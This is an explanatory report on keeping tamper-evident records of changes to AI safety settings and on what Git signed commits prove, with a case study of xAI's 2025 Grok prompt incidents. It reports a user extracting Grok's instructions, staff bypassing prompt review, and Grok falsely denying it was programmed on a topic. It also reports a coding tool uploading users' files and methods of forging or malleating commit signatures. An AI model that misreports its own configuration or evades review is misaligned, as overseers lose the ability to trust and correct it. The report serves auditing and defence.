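# Signed commits, provenance and tamper-evident logs for the change history of AI safety configuration

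## What counts as AI safety configuration, and what must a record of its changes show?

AI safety configuration is the settings, outside a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training), that limit or steer what an AI service does. It includes the system prompt, which gives the model the developer's instructions before the user's message, the filters that check incoming and outgoing text, the thresholds at which those filters act, and the flags that switch them on or off. One person can change a threshold in a few minutes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive.

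People outside the company rarely see such a change, and colleagues may miss it too. Anyone who later wants to know who loosened a safeguard, when, and with whose approval has to rely on a record and trust that nobody has edited it since. Software engineers use tools such as signed commits and tamper-evident logs to make later alterations detectable. How well these tools work for prompts and filters depends on where the settings are stored and what the record contains.

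### From the user's message to the reply

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, handles a request. A customer bundles filter settings into a "guardrail". When a user's message arrives, Bedrock checks it against all the guardrail's filters at once to save time. If a filter intervenes, the user gets a preset refusal and Bedrock discards the model's work. Otherwise, the model's reply goes through a second check. If the reply fails, Bedrock returns the preset refusal or masks the sensitive details. Between the two checks, the model receives the user's message with the system prompt that the application has placed ahead of it.

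Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is an Indonesian page that contains a real system prompt, the English instructions for one of the company's Claude models. The version of 9 November 2026 is thousands of words long. Under its rules on self-harm, Claude should not suggest pain or sensory shock as a way of coping, or give precise diet or exercise numbers to someone who shows signs of disordered eating. The prompt also has a placeholder near the end for the current date and time. Software fills this in before the model receives the text, so the filled-in version, called the rendered prompt, always differs slightly from the text on file.

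The page also carries the 30 October version of the prompt, which describes extra safety measures on the Fable 5.1 model for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" (research on language models). The matching November sentence, about Fable 5.2, mentions only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have dropped a safeguard, or somebody may have just tidied the sentence. A reader can't tell which, because each entry gives a date and a text but no author, approver or reason.

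Filters usually rest on a classifier, a model that sorts text instead of writing it. OpenAI offers one that scores a message in 13 categories, three of them about self-harm, from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the message belongs in the category. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so the developer has to pick the number at which something happens. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, a page of documentation for the software AISIX, shows how an operator does that. The operator chooses a category and enters a threshold, and the filter acts when

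score ≥ threshold

so a lower threshold blocks more. There is a trap in the design. Once the operator has listed any category, AISIX ignores all the unlisted ones, even those that OpenAI's classifier has flagged. An operator who adds a first threshold for violence, and nothing else, thereby switches off the filter for self-harm.

Several other choices matter as much as the threshold. In the AISIX dashboard, the operator can set a filter to log its findings without blocking anything, so every message gets through even though the threshold hasn't changed. Anthropic's prompt describes another possible action, sending certain questions from its Fable models to Opus 5 for an answer, which the company says happens in under 5% of sessions on average. Systems also differ in what happens when a filter fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warns that if the filter is down or too slow, the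 request still completes, unfiltered. The reply has the ordinary success code, and only an error message inside it shows that it wasn't filtered. When OpenAI's check fails, the developer gets an error instead of scores and must decide in code what to do next. If the developer streams replies piece by piece, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the whole reply has been generated, when the user may already have read it.

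It seems better to classify a setting by its effect than by its label. By that test, the failure rule and the choice to stream replies both belong in the record, even though few engineers would label streaming a safety setting.

### Where the settings sit

Some developers keep prompts in a code repository, which preserves successive versions of files. xAI has a public one for the prompts of its Grok chatbot. AWS grades teams' practice in numbered levels, and a versioned repository with peer review reaches only level two. Level three adds formal stages (draft, review, active, archived) and requires approval to move between them. Below level two, according to AWS, teams commonly discover only after an incident that their test and live settings differ.

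Filter settings are often stored outside the application's repository. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, an administrator selects risks and actions in a web console, and Foundry saves the resulting guardrail as an object in the customer's cloud account. The guardrail takes effect as soon as it is assigned. This need not change any file in the repository, so an auditor who reads only the repository would miss it. Other developers keep thresholds in an ordinary database, where one command can replace 0.70 with 0.90 and erase the old value unless someone has set up a change history.

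Safety configuration can also be stored in a fourth place, a feature-flag service. A feature flag is a switch that engineers can flip while the software runs, and according to Datadog's *Dynamic Configuration*, it can hold settings as well as an on or off value. LaunchDarkly, which sells such a service, lets customers store whole prompts there, and edits take effect immediately without a new release of the application. Customers can also apply different safety filters by type of user or by geography, in which case there is no single threshold to record.

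Settings in one of these stores can also override those in another. Microsoft lets a program name a different guardrail in the header of a single request, overriding the one set in the console. Developers using Google's Gemini models can set thresholds in each request. For Gemini 2.5 and later, Google's *Safety settings* gives "Off" as the default for any category they leave out, so deleting a line can switch off a filter. A record must therefore capture both the edits people make and the values that result once overrides and defaults are applied.

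### An invented change and its record

Suppose a company runs a chat service whose self-harm filter acts at scores of 0.70 and above. The filter keeps stopping people who describe their own distress and ask for help. Engineer A proposes raising the threshold to 0.90, and Engineer B approves. The new value goes live for 10% of traffic at 10:00 on Monday and for all traffic at 16:00. At 16:00 that Wednesday, the company goes back to 0.70 because harmful replies have been getting through.

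The change affects text that scores at least 0.70 and less than 0.90. A message at 0.82 would have met the filter on Sunday and would have passed on Tuesday. On Monday between 10:00 and 16:00 its fate depended on which group the request fell into. An entry that read "0.90 from Monday" would be wrong for most of that day's users. A full record would look more like this:

| Field | What the entry should hold |
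|---|---|
| Setting | Self-harm threshold, with the version of the classifier behind it |
| Old and new values | 0.70 to 0.90; the filter acts less often |
| Author | Engineer A |
| Approver | Engineer B, for this exact value |
| Time | When A proposed the change, when B approved it, when it went live |
| Reason | The filter was stopping people who asked for help |
| Where and how long live | 10% of traffic, Monday 10:00 to 16:00; all traffic, Monday 16:00 to Wednesday 16:00 |

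The return to 0.70 is a change in its own right and needs its own entry, with an author and an approver.

Commercial tools already collect much of this. CloudBees' flag service logs the time, the team member who requested or made the change, whether a colleague accepted it, and any change in the percentage of traffic. CloudBees does not list a written reason among the logged items. LaunchDarkly's *Change history*, in a 2024 copy, includes an action for bypassing a required approval. Logging that action is useful, but because the requirement can be bypassed, its existence is no evidence that B approved anything.

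An entry should state in words whether the filter will act more or less often, because the old and new values alone can mislead. For example, the entry "self-harm: medium to high" would mean a looser filter at Microsoft, where the setting is the lowest severity that the filter will flag. At Amazon it would mean a tighter one. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a filter at HIGH strength blocks even content that the classifier flags with LOW confidence. Microsoft's own page seems to confuse the direction of its scale. It describes the "Low" threshold as flagging everything of low severity and above, which catches the most, but also calls it the "least restrictive setting".

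Numeric thresholds have a different weakness, since the meaning of 0.70 depends on the classifier that produced the score. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its classifier and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration. AWS updates its filter models automatically. The same threshold could therefore block different messages in March and June, even though the customer's log shows no change. This is why the first row of the table includes the classifier's version, although a customer can record it only if the supplier discloses it.

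### Hashes, signatures and commits

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters. If someone changes 0.70 to 0.90 anywhere in a file of ten thousand lines, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. So if the company gives an auditor the hash of its configuration file on Monday, the auditor can check whether the file the company hands over on Friday is the same one. The auditor can't tell from the hash alone who wrote the file or whether any server loaded it.

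Digital signatures help establish who made a change. Engineer A holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file to make a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. If even one character of the file changes after signing, the check fails. The signature ties the file to the key but doesn't show who used the key.

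Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, records work as a series of commits. Each commit points to a snapshot of all the files and holds the author's name, the date, a message and the identifier of the previous commit. Git hashes all of this to compute the commit's own identifier. If someone alters an old commit, its identifier changes, and so do the identifiers of all the commits after it. Anyone who noted down the latest identifier before the change will see that it no longer matches.

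By default, the name and date in a Git commit are text supplied by the person making it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, gives a harmless example. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks Anthropic's published prompts, had an AI model build a Git repository of them, with commits back-dated to match the prompts' dates, so that versions would be easy to compare. He explains openly that the history is artificial, but anybody who hasn't read the explanation will see an ordinary history. Someone with worse motives could do the same without disclosing it. A signed commit, which carries a digital signature over its contents, makes it harder to commit under another engineer's name, though the signer still chooses the date.

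### Four ways a record can be wrong

Integrity means that nobody has altered the record. It fails if someone edits Monday's entry on Thursday to change the new value to 0.75. Authenticity means that the people named in the record did what it attributes to them. It fails if A logged in with B's password and approved the change alone. Hashes help with integrity and signatures with authenticity.

Completeness is harder. If someone also switched the filter to log-only for an hour on Tuesday, directly in the database, and this created no log entry, an auditor would get the wrong history even if every entry in the log was unaltered and correctly signed. Gaps can also arise innocently when records expire. According to the current version of LaunchDarkly's *Change history*, customers on its Foundation plan can see only the last 30 days of changes to the account, although the rest of their history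 is unlimited.

Correspondence means that the record matches what ran. Suppose that on Wednesday one server failed to reload its settings and went on using 0.90 for another week. The log would still be an intact, authentic and complete list of decisions, but it would be wrong about the settings in use. Engineers call this drift. The AISIX documentation advises users of the open-source edition to confirm that the reload succeeded before they test anything. Published prompts can also differ from what runs. Anthropic explains in *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, and that other chats, including those with web search on, use versions it doesn't publish. When xAI blamed a line in Grok's prompt for antisemitic replies in 2025, Willison noticed that the line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published.

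Correspondence is probably the most important of the four for users, since the running filter is what protects them. Hashes and signatures help least with it, because they work on files and can't check what a server is actually running.

### Who might want the record to be wrong

How strong a record needs to be depends on who might tamper with it. For example, an outsider who has stolen A's password and signing key can raise the threshold, and the entry will carry A's name and a valid signature. The outsider usually has no control over logs on other systems, so there is a fair chance that the change will show up, but under the wrong name.

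An insider with write access doesn't need to steal anything. This could be A, impatient with review, or an administrator who can edit the database directly, bypass an approval or name a laxer guardrail in a request header. The risk to the record's completeness is greater in this case because an insider knows which routes leave no entry. If the same person also administers the log, the log's integrity is in doubt too. The usual defence is to separate those duties so that nobody can both change a safeguard and edit its history.

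That defence doesn't work against the developer itself. The company issues the keys, runs the servers, stores the logs and chooses what an auditor sees. After a death or a lawsuit, it may have a strong motive to show that the threshold never moved. It could write a new history the week before the audit and have real employees sign every commit with real keys, and the checks that would catch Engineer A would all pass. Records that outsiders already hold limit what the company can fake. If the auditor received the hash of the configuration file on Monday, the company can't later substitute a different file for that day, though the hash doesn't prove that the company was actually running that file.

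## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed without review in 2025?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. People can talk to it on its own website, or tag @grok under a post on the social network X and get a public reply. Three times in 2025, a change to Grok's instructions went badly enough that the company had to explain itself. It blamed an employee for the first, an unauthorised modification for the second and old code for the third. After the second, it promised published prompts and stricter review, so the third, less than eight weeks later, became an unplanned test of those promises.

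### February: the rule about Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025. Within days, a user on X asked it who the biggest disinformation spreader on the network was, and told it to print out all the instructions it was following. As eWeek reported, the list that came back included a rule to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Reason (2025) describes the same rule turning up in a setting that displays the model's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the rule was part of Grok's search instructions. It therefore limited what Grok could draw on, and someone who read only the finished answer would have had no hint that anything was missing.

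Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who ran its engineering, confirmed the change on Sunday 23 February. He wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI, whom he didn't name, had "pushed the change without asking", believing it would help. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as adding that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, that Musk had no part in it, and that "the system is working as it should".

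He had a point, since users did catch the bad line within days. But xAI hadn't yet published its prompts. They were open only in the sense that Grok would repeat its instructions when asked, which at best gave an outsider the current text, without earlier versions, dates or authors. Babuschkin also wrote that he wished the employee had asked him for confirmation first, which suggests that one engineer could change the live prompt without needing a colleague's approval.

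He had defended xAI's openness in a post saying that the company deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks of Grok. By July someone had deleted the post, and Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* had to quote it from a screenshot.

xAI never said when the rule went live or exactly when it came out. Grok 3 was so new that the rule can't have been in its prompt for more than about a week.

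### May: the "white genocide" replies

Early on Wednesday 14 May, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on X with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Users had asked how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name, or what a baseball player earned. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, shared a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?", and Grok again replied about the alleged genocide.

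Golbeck told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that chatbot output normally varies but these replies kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer. Her inference was sensible, and outsiders had little other evidence. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that CNBC reproduced the replies, then asked Grok whether its makers had programmed it to promote the subject, and it answered no. Questioning the chatbot had exposed the rule in February, but in May it produced a denial that xAI's explanation soon undercut.

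xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then posted a statement late on Thursday. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduced the statement, which said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about "3:15 AM PST" on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also admitted that the person had circumvented "our existing code review process for prompt changes".

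This admission is the most important part of the statement because it shows that xAI had a review process covering prompts by May at the latest, and somebody changed the live prompt anyway. The process must have been either a written rule that staff were expected to follow, or a software check that blocked new prompts until a second person approved them but could be bypassed. xAI didn't say which, so nobody outside the company can judge how hard the process was to evade.

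xAI also didn't say who was responsible or give a motive. The Associated Press wrote that an employee made the change, and xAI's promise to stop "xAI employees" from doing it again suggests the same. Engadget noted that the company also didn't say what happened to the staff involved.

The stated time is ambiguous by an hour. "PST" means Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May. Read literally, 3:15 PST was 4:15 in California, or 11:15 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). People who type "PST" in summer usually mean local time, which would put the change at 10:15 UTC. An employee who logged in at 3:40 local time would have arrived 25 minutes after the change if "PST" meant local time, and would probably be innocent, but 35 minutes before it if "PST" was literal.

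It is even less clear when the incident ended. Platformer reports that the replies about white genocide stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI said it had reversed the modification but did not say when. The deletions were understandable, but they made it harder for outsiders to work out when the first and last affected replies appeared.

The scope of the change is also in doubt. In mid-May, Grok told users it was sceptical that the Nazis had killed about 6 million Jews. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. If so, the change affected more than the one political topic in xAI's statement. Outsiders can't check this because xAI described the inserted instruction without quoting it.

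xAI announced its remedies in the same statement. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, though it didn't describe them. And it would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

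In theory, these measures were reasonable. The extra checks might stop an engineer acting alone, and a monitoring team can respond to a bad change that nobody has recorded. Publishing the prompts mainly protects the history, since the company can't quietly rewrite a prompt that outsiders have already copied.

### July: old instructions return

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited Grok's published prompt. The new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

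xAI's explanation didn't mention the weekend's edit as the cause. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company traced the trouble to an update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed an "upstream code path", which presumably means software that does its work before the model receives its text. It brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, old ones that engineers had retired without removing them from the system.

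The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 PM Pacific (6 PM Eastern). This fits Czopek's timeline, in which Grok's account started to disown its earlier posts at around the same time.

By then the public had begun to hear different explanations. That evening, a post from Grok's own account attributed the behaviour to "an earlier model iteration". Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI did not apologise and blame the deprecated code until late on Friday 11 July. Musk's explanation is compatible with xAI's, since the old instructions could have made Grok too compliant, but nothing in xAI's explanation supports the first one. An auditor would be unwise to accept a chatbot's posts as evidence about its own configuration.

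xAI's engineers found the harmful text by experiment. They ran what they called ablations, which means taking parts out and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines they settled on. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and another to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI said that these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. A good change record would have told the engineers which lines had arrived at 11 PM, although they would still have needed experiments to learn which of them did the damage.

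xAI didn't call the July update unauthorised, and it blamed no employee. The update may even have gone through review. A reviewer who reads a change to upstream code sees program logic, and could approve it without ever seeing the sentences that the logic will add to a prompt. That is speculation, but it would explain how a company that had just tightened its rules on prompt changes could let one through.

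### How much of the record is public

If an auditor tried to write a change record for each incident from xAI's public statements and the press reports, the result would look like this:

| | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the instruction | Public, because Grok recited it | Described but not quoted | Three lines quoted |
| Author | Unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not identified | Not identified |
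| Approver | None, according to Babuschkin | None through the normal process | Not stated |
| Went live | Not stated | 14 May, "3:15 AM PST" | 7 July, about 11 PM Pacific |
| Reason | The employee "thought it would help" | Not stated | Not stated |
| How long live | At most about a week | Not stated; replies stopped within hours | 16 hours |

xAI may hold all the missing facts internally. There is also a decent case for keeping an engineer's name from an angry public, and an auditor could receive it in confidence. The same excuse doesn't cover the other gaps. xAI could have explained how someone got around the review in May, or whether anyone reviewed the July update, without identifying a single employee.

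### Did the May remedies help in July?

Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the prompt history on GitHub. He concluded that xAI's manual process for updating the repository was "clearly not adequate for the job" and urged the company to update it automatically whenever it deployed new prompts.

Automation would prevent forgotten updates, but it might not have caught this change. The published files are Jinja templates, and upstream code can alter the rendered prompt while the template stays the same, as a later experiment on template variables demonstrates. If xAI's account is accurate, a system that copied every template to GitHub could still have missed the deprecated lines. To catch them, the company would have had to publish, or at least record, the final text that the model received. Willison's proposal would cover this only if "prompts" means that final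 text.

The monitoring also looks slow. xAI said it noticed the bad responses "on the morning of July 8". If that means morning in California, at least three hours passed before the shutdown at about 3 PM. A round-the-clock team ought to have been quicker, particularly since the May replies had stopped within a few hours. xAI didn't say whether the team was in place by July, or whether its own staff noticed the posts before users complained. There is no public evidence either way about the additional review checks.

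Publishing the instructions did help somewhat that month. Anyone could see the 4 July weekend edit in the repository, and The Verge reported it on 7 July, before the worst posts appeared. Journalists could therefore ask about the wording while it was still new, whereas in February they had depended on a user who happened to ask the right question.

This success also made the published edit the obvious suspect, because the public didn't yet know about the deprecated code when Czopek's article appeared on 10 July. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, one of the experts she interviewed, reasoned that turning up the dial for political incorrectness gets you a flood of politically incorrect posts. A day later, xAI blamed lines that weren't in the repository. The published edit may also have contributed, but outsiders can't separate the two effects. An incomplete record can mislead people more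 than a missing one, because they tend to look for the cause among the changes they can see.

xAI did better a few days later, when it found two faults in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, found the MechaHitler jokes and adopted the name. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said and tried to agree. xAI announced that it had adjusted the prompts and shared the details on GitHub, where Willison could link to the individual commits. One added a rule that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". Another added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction, and Willison could follow this small revision too.

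In this case an outsider could connect a reported fault with the exact words meant to fix it, which is far more than users could do in February. But the commits came from xAI, and they can't prove that the live service loaded the new text. They also don't make up for the missing line. A repository that omits one edit is still useful to a researcher studying how xAI writes prompts, but an investigator looking for the cause of a particular incident may need the omitted edit.

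### What became of the repository

xAI's publishing was irregular even in 2025. In late October of that year, xAI's list of public repositories gave 2 September as the last update to its prompts, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, on 19 September. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies that the non-profit published in November, nevertheless credits xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts.

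An update to the repository followed on 18 November 2025, the day after the release of Grok 4.1. It was still the latest in September 2026, when xAI's list showed recent updates to several other projects. In about May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automated profile of the repository, had recorded no commit for six months and rated the maintainers "Inactive", although its summary calls the repository "actively updated".

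xAI went on to release Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August. It's hard to believe that both ran on the November 2025 prompts unchanged, but the repository can't show whether they did, because it would look the same if xAI had changed the prompts without publishing the changes. People kept filing issues, and the number of open ones, which are comments and complaints awaiting an answer, rose from 46 to 66 between the two versions of the list. Willison, writing in 2026, no longer counted xAI among the publishers and called Anthropic the only major lab that releases the system prompts of its chat products.

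Anyone looking for these records now also has to know that the company has changed its name several times. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, and the AI business became SpaceXAI in July, as reported in Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, in early October, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI. By the end of that month the company was running a partner programme under the new name. Its website also uses that name, but its GitHub account is still "xai-org".

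SpaceXSI's news page has an entry dated 6 May 2026 announcing that "SpaceXSI" has signed an agreement with Anthropic, but Musk didn't announce that name until five months later. Somebody has evidently updated the name in old entries without changing their dates. There is no reason to suspect bad intent, but a reader who didn't know when the name changed would assume the wording was original. A dated web page of safety settings could be edited and misread in the same way.

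Grok Build, the company's coding tool, is a more serious example of a missing history. In July 2026, users discovered that running it could upload their whole working folder to the company's cloud storage. One person reported losing control of passwords and private documents this way. The company disabled the feature and released the tool's entire code on 15 July, including its system prompts and remnants of the upload code. Willison (2026) measured the release at 844,530 lines in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. All of it arrived in a single commit with no development history, so researchers could inspect how the tool worked on the day of release, but not when the upload feature was added, who wrote it, or whether anyone had approved it.

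## What does a signed commit prove?

In May 2025, xAI told the public that somebody had changed Grok's prompt but did not say who. Requiring a signed commit for every prompt change would have tied the change to somebody's key, provided that the change went through Git. How much this would have proved depends on what Git puts in a commit and which parts the signature covers.

### Inside a commit

Git stores a commit as a few lines of text. If Engineer A raised the self-harm threshold to 0.90 and signed the change, the commit would look roughly like this, with shortened hashes and an invented date:

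```
tree 5d1f...
parent 9be2...
author Engineer A <a@example.com> 1788772320 +0000
committer Engineer A <a@example.com> 1788772320 +0000
gpgsig (A's signature)

Raise self-harm threshold to 0.90: filter stops people asking for help
```

The "tree" line holds the hash of a list of files and folders, and that list gives a hash for each file. The "parent" line holds the identifier of the previous commit. The long numbers are the two dates, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, and both are 09:12 UTC on Monday 7 September 2026. The commit doesn't record the old value, 0.70. Git finds it by comparing A's snapshot with the parent's, so an auditor needs both commits to see what changed.

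Because of these lines, editing an old commit changes every later identifier. A new threshold changes the file's hash, then the tree's, then the commit's, which the next commit includes as its parent. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, explains that hashing the latest commit therefore amounts to hashing everything before it, potentially millions of files and commits. An auditor who holds the identifier of Monday's commit can detect changes to anything up to Monday, but can't tell whether there was another commit on Tuesday.

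### Which bytes the signature covers

According to Git's documentation, the signing program receives the text of the commit and returns a signature, which Git embeds in the "gpgsig" header. To check the signature, Git removes that header and tests the signature against the remaining text. The signature therefore directly covers the tree's hash, the parent's identifier, the author's and committer's names, email addresses and dates, and the message. It covers the files and the earlier history only through their hashes. It does not cover the branch name, the uploader's identity or any review comments.

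Software that verifies signatures sometimes fails to check exactly the right bytes. iter.ca's *Malleating Git commit signatures* describes an old fault in GitLab, which skipped some of the lines it should have checked, so an attacker could add a different author to a signed commit. According to Mondoo, versions of the signing tool gitsign before 0.16.0 also had a fault: they checked a re-encoded copy of the commit, so a malformed commit could pass while Git itself showed different files. An auditor can reduce this risk by checking important commits with more than one program.

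A commit's signature is computed over the rest of the commit's text, and its identifier is then computed over the whole text, including the signature. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone without A's key can therefore create a second commit with a new identifier by rewriting A's signature in a different but still valid form. The second commit has the same files, names and dates, and GitHub also labels it "Verified". Jacob Ginesin, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, published this finding in July 2026, when neither Git nor any hosting platform had dealt with the problem.

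This trick can't change 0.90 to another number, and according to iter.ca it probably doesn't matter in practice. It probably matters a little for a change record, because if a company keeps a list of banned commit identifiers, a copy of a banned commit could get past it. Recording the hash of the settings file next to the commit's identifier would avoid this, because the copy contains the same file.

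### Author, committer and pusher

The author is the person who wrote the change, and the committer is the person who recorded it in Git. They are usually the same person, but they can differ. In the Linux kernel, for example, contributors email their changes and only a few people commit them. The pusher is the person who uploads the commit to the shared repository. The pusher has to log in, but a commit has no field for the pusher's name.

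Willison could back-date his commits because Git doesn't check the dates, names or email addresses in them. Signing a commit doesn't correct a false name or date. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows that anyone can commit as the chief executive of Vercel, a software company, by typing in his name and email address.

The signature also comes only from the committer. If B commits a change, names A as its author and signs with B's own key, the signature will verify even if A has never heard of the change. Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, in *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, propose that Git add a second signature for the author.

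The pusher's identity is better evidence, since the platform has checked a login, but outsiders have had trouble getting it. Holtgrave and colleagues had to use a public GitHub feed that reached back only 90 days and 300 events per project. They collected 437,211 commits pushed between April and July 2024. The author, committer and pusher were the same account in only 30.1% of them. Most of the mismatches are probably innocent, because bots push commits for people and reviewers merge their colleagues' work. So an investigator can learn very little from a mismatch alone.

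In October 2026, GitHub began to keep a permanent record of who pushed each commit. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) also introduces a rule that rejects a push if the committer's email address isn't one the pusher has verified. So far only some enterprise customers have access. For a company that wants to know who changed a filter, the push record may be as useful as the signature, because A can't type in the pusher's name.

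### What stands behind a key

A valid signature doesn't show who used the key, whether the signer had read the change, or whether they wanted a looser filter. Many engineers have Git sign everything automatically, and Holtgrave and colleagues found that 19 of the 55 advice documents they analysed recommend this. Signing then requires no separate decision. In *This Week in Source Control*, Nesbitt (2026) reports that in a preview of Git 2.98, the `git history` command now signs the commits it rewrites if automatic signing is on. An altered commit can therefore have a valid new signature.

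Engineers can sign commits with several kinds of key. PGP is an old system for signing and encrypting email, SSH is the standard way to log in to remote computers, and S/MIME is the email standard that many large organisations use. Gitsign, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, replaces the long-lived key with a temporary one.

| Method | What ties the key to a person | How long the key lasts |
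|---|---|---|
| PGP | The engineer makes a key and adds it to a GitHub account | Until it expires or the engineer revokes it |
| SSH | The same, often with the key the engineer already uses to log in | No built-in expiry |
| S/MIME | A certificate from the engineer's organisation | Until the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it |
| Gitsign | A certificate issued after a login in the browser | A short time |

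SSH is the easiest to set up. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, engineers can reuse the key they log in with, but a thief who copies that key can then both push and sign commits. S/MIME suits a company that wants to issue identities itself, though the certificates have to trace back to an authority that GitHub trusts. Holtgrave and colleagues found that only two of 538 S/MIME signatures passed GitHub's check. The rest failed mostly because GitHub couldn't verify the certificate.

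With gitsign, A runs the usual commit command and logs in through a browser window. According to Chainguard, a security firm, gitsign makes a temporary key and obtains a short-lived certificate that names the identity behind the login. It also adds an entry to a transparency log, an append-only log whose operator must be able to prove that nobody has removed or rewritten anything. A has no permanent key to lose, but anyone who takes over A's login can still sign as A, so the company has to protect the login as carefully as it would a permanent key.

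GitHub labelled gitsign's signatures "Unverified" when Holtgrave and colleagues presented their study in February 2025. Sigstore says this is because GitHub doesn't include Sigstore among the authorities it trusts, and because an ordinary check rejects expired certificates, and gitsign's certificates expire quickly. The checker has to consult the log to confirm that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. A company could therefore adopt gitsign, the method that leaves the least for an attacker to steal, and still have its commits labelled "Unverified".

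### Lost keys, stolen keys and the "Verified" label

If a signer loses a PGP key, their old signatures can still be verified as long as somebody has kept the public key, but often nobody has. GitHub lacked the matching public key for 10% of the users' PGP signatures in the study, and only about a third of the PGP keys on GitHub were also on a public keyserver. SSH has no public keyserver, so an outsider checking an SSH signature usually has to rely on GitHub for the key.

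Theft is harder to deal with, because GitHub checks a signature only once, when the commit arrives, and stores the result with the time. The commit stays "Verified" even if the key later expires, A revokes it or A leaves the company. This prevents years of legitimate commits from becoming "Unverified" whenever someone resigns. But it also means that if a thief signs a commit with A's key on Monday and A revokes the key on Tuesday, the thief's commit stays "Verified".

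An auditor should therefore compare the time of the theft with the time of GitHub's check, which appears when the cursor rests on the label. This thief can't have signed a commit that GitHub verified on the Friday before the theft. The date inside the commit isn't reliable evidence because a thief could type an earlier one. The auditor would need an independent timestamp to avoid relying on GitHub's record as well.

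GitHub normally puts no label on an unsigned commit, so a forgery in A's name looks like ordinary unsigned work. If A turns on "vigilant mode", which is off by default, GitHub marks unsigned commits in A's name "Unverified". It also marks a commit "Partially verified" if B signs it but it names A as author, because B's signature is no evidence that A agreed.

Some "Verified" commits aren't signed with the engineer's key. When A edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key and lists itself as the committer. The signature then shows that GitHub accepted a change from someone logged in as A. Someone who got into A's account could therefore raise the threshold in a browser and get a "Verified" label without A's signing key. The label also depends on GitHub's software working correctly. *Forging signed commits on GitHub* describes a flaw, reported in April 2023 and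 fixed that June, that let people create commits under false author names that were signed with GitHub's key.

A genuine signature can also be lost when a change is merged. If B accepts A's work with the "Rebase and merge" button, GitHub makes a modified copy of A's commit. GitHub doesn't have A's private key and doesn't sign the copy with its own, so the main branch gets an unsigned version of a change that A had signed.

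### How many projects sign their commits

Holtgrave and colleagues measured how often people sign in open-source software that other software relies on. They ranked projects by the number of packages that depend on them, drew on 17 package managers and removed duplicates and copies. They aimed for 50,000 projects and kept 328 more, which makes 50,328. (The paper's introduction has 50,628, apparently a slip, since the abstract and the description of the method both give the lower number.)

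In 72.1% of the projects, no one had ever signed a commit, and only 0.2%, or about 100 projects, had every commit signed. Among committers, 95.4% had never signed a commit and 2.0% had signed all of theirs. The study counted each email address as a separate committer, so a person with three addresses counts three times. Of the nearly 26 million commits, 15.7% were signed, but GitHub had made almost three quarters of those signatures with its own key.

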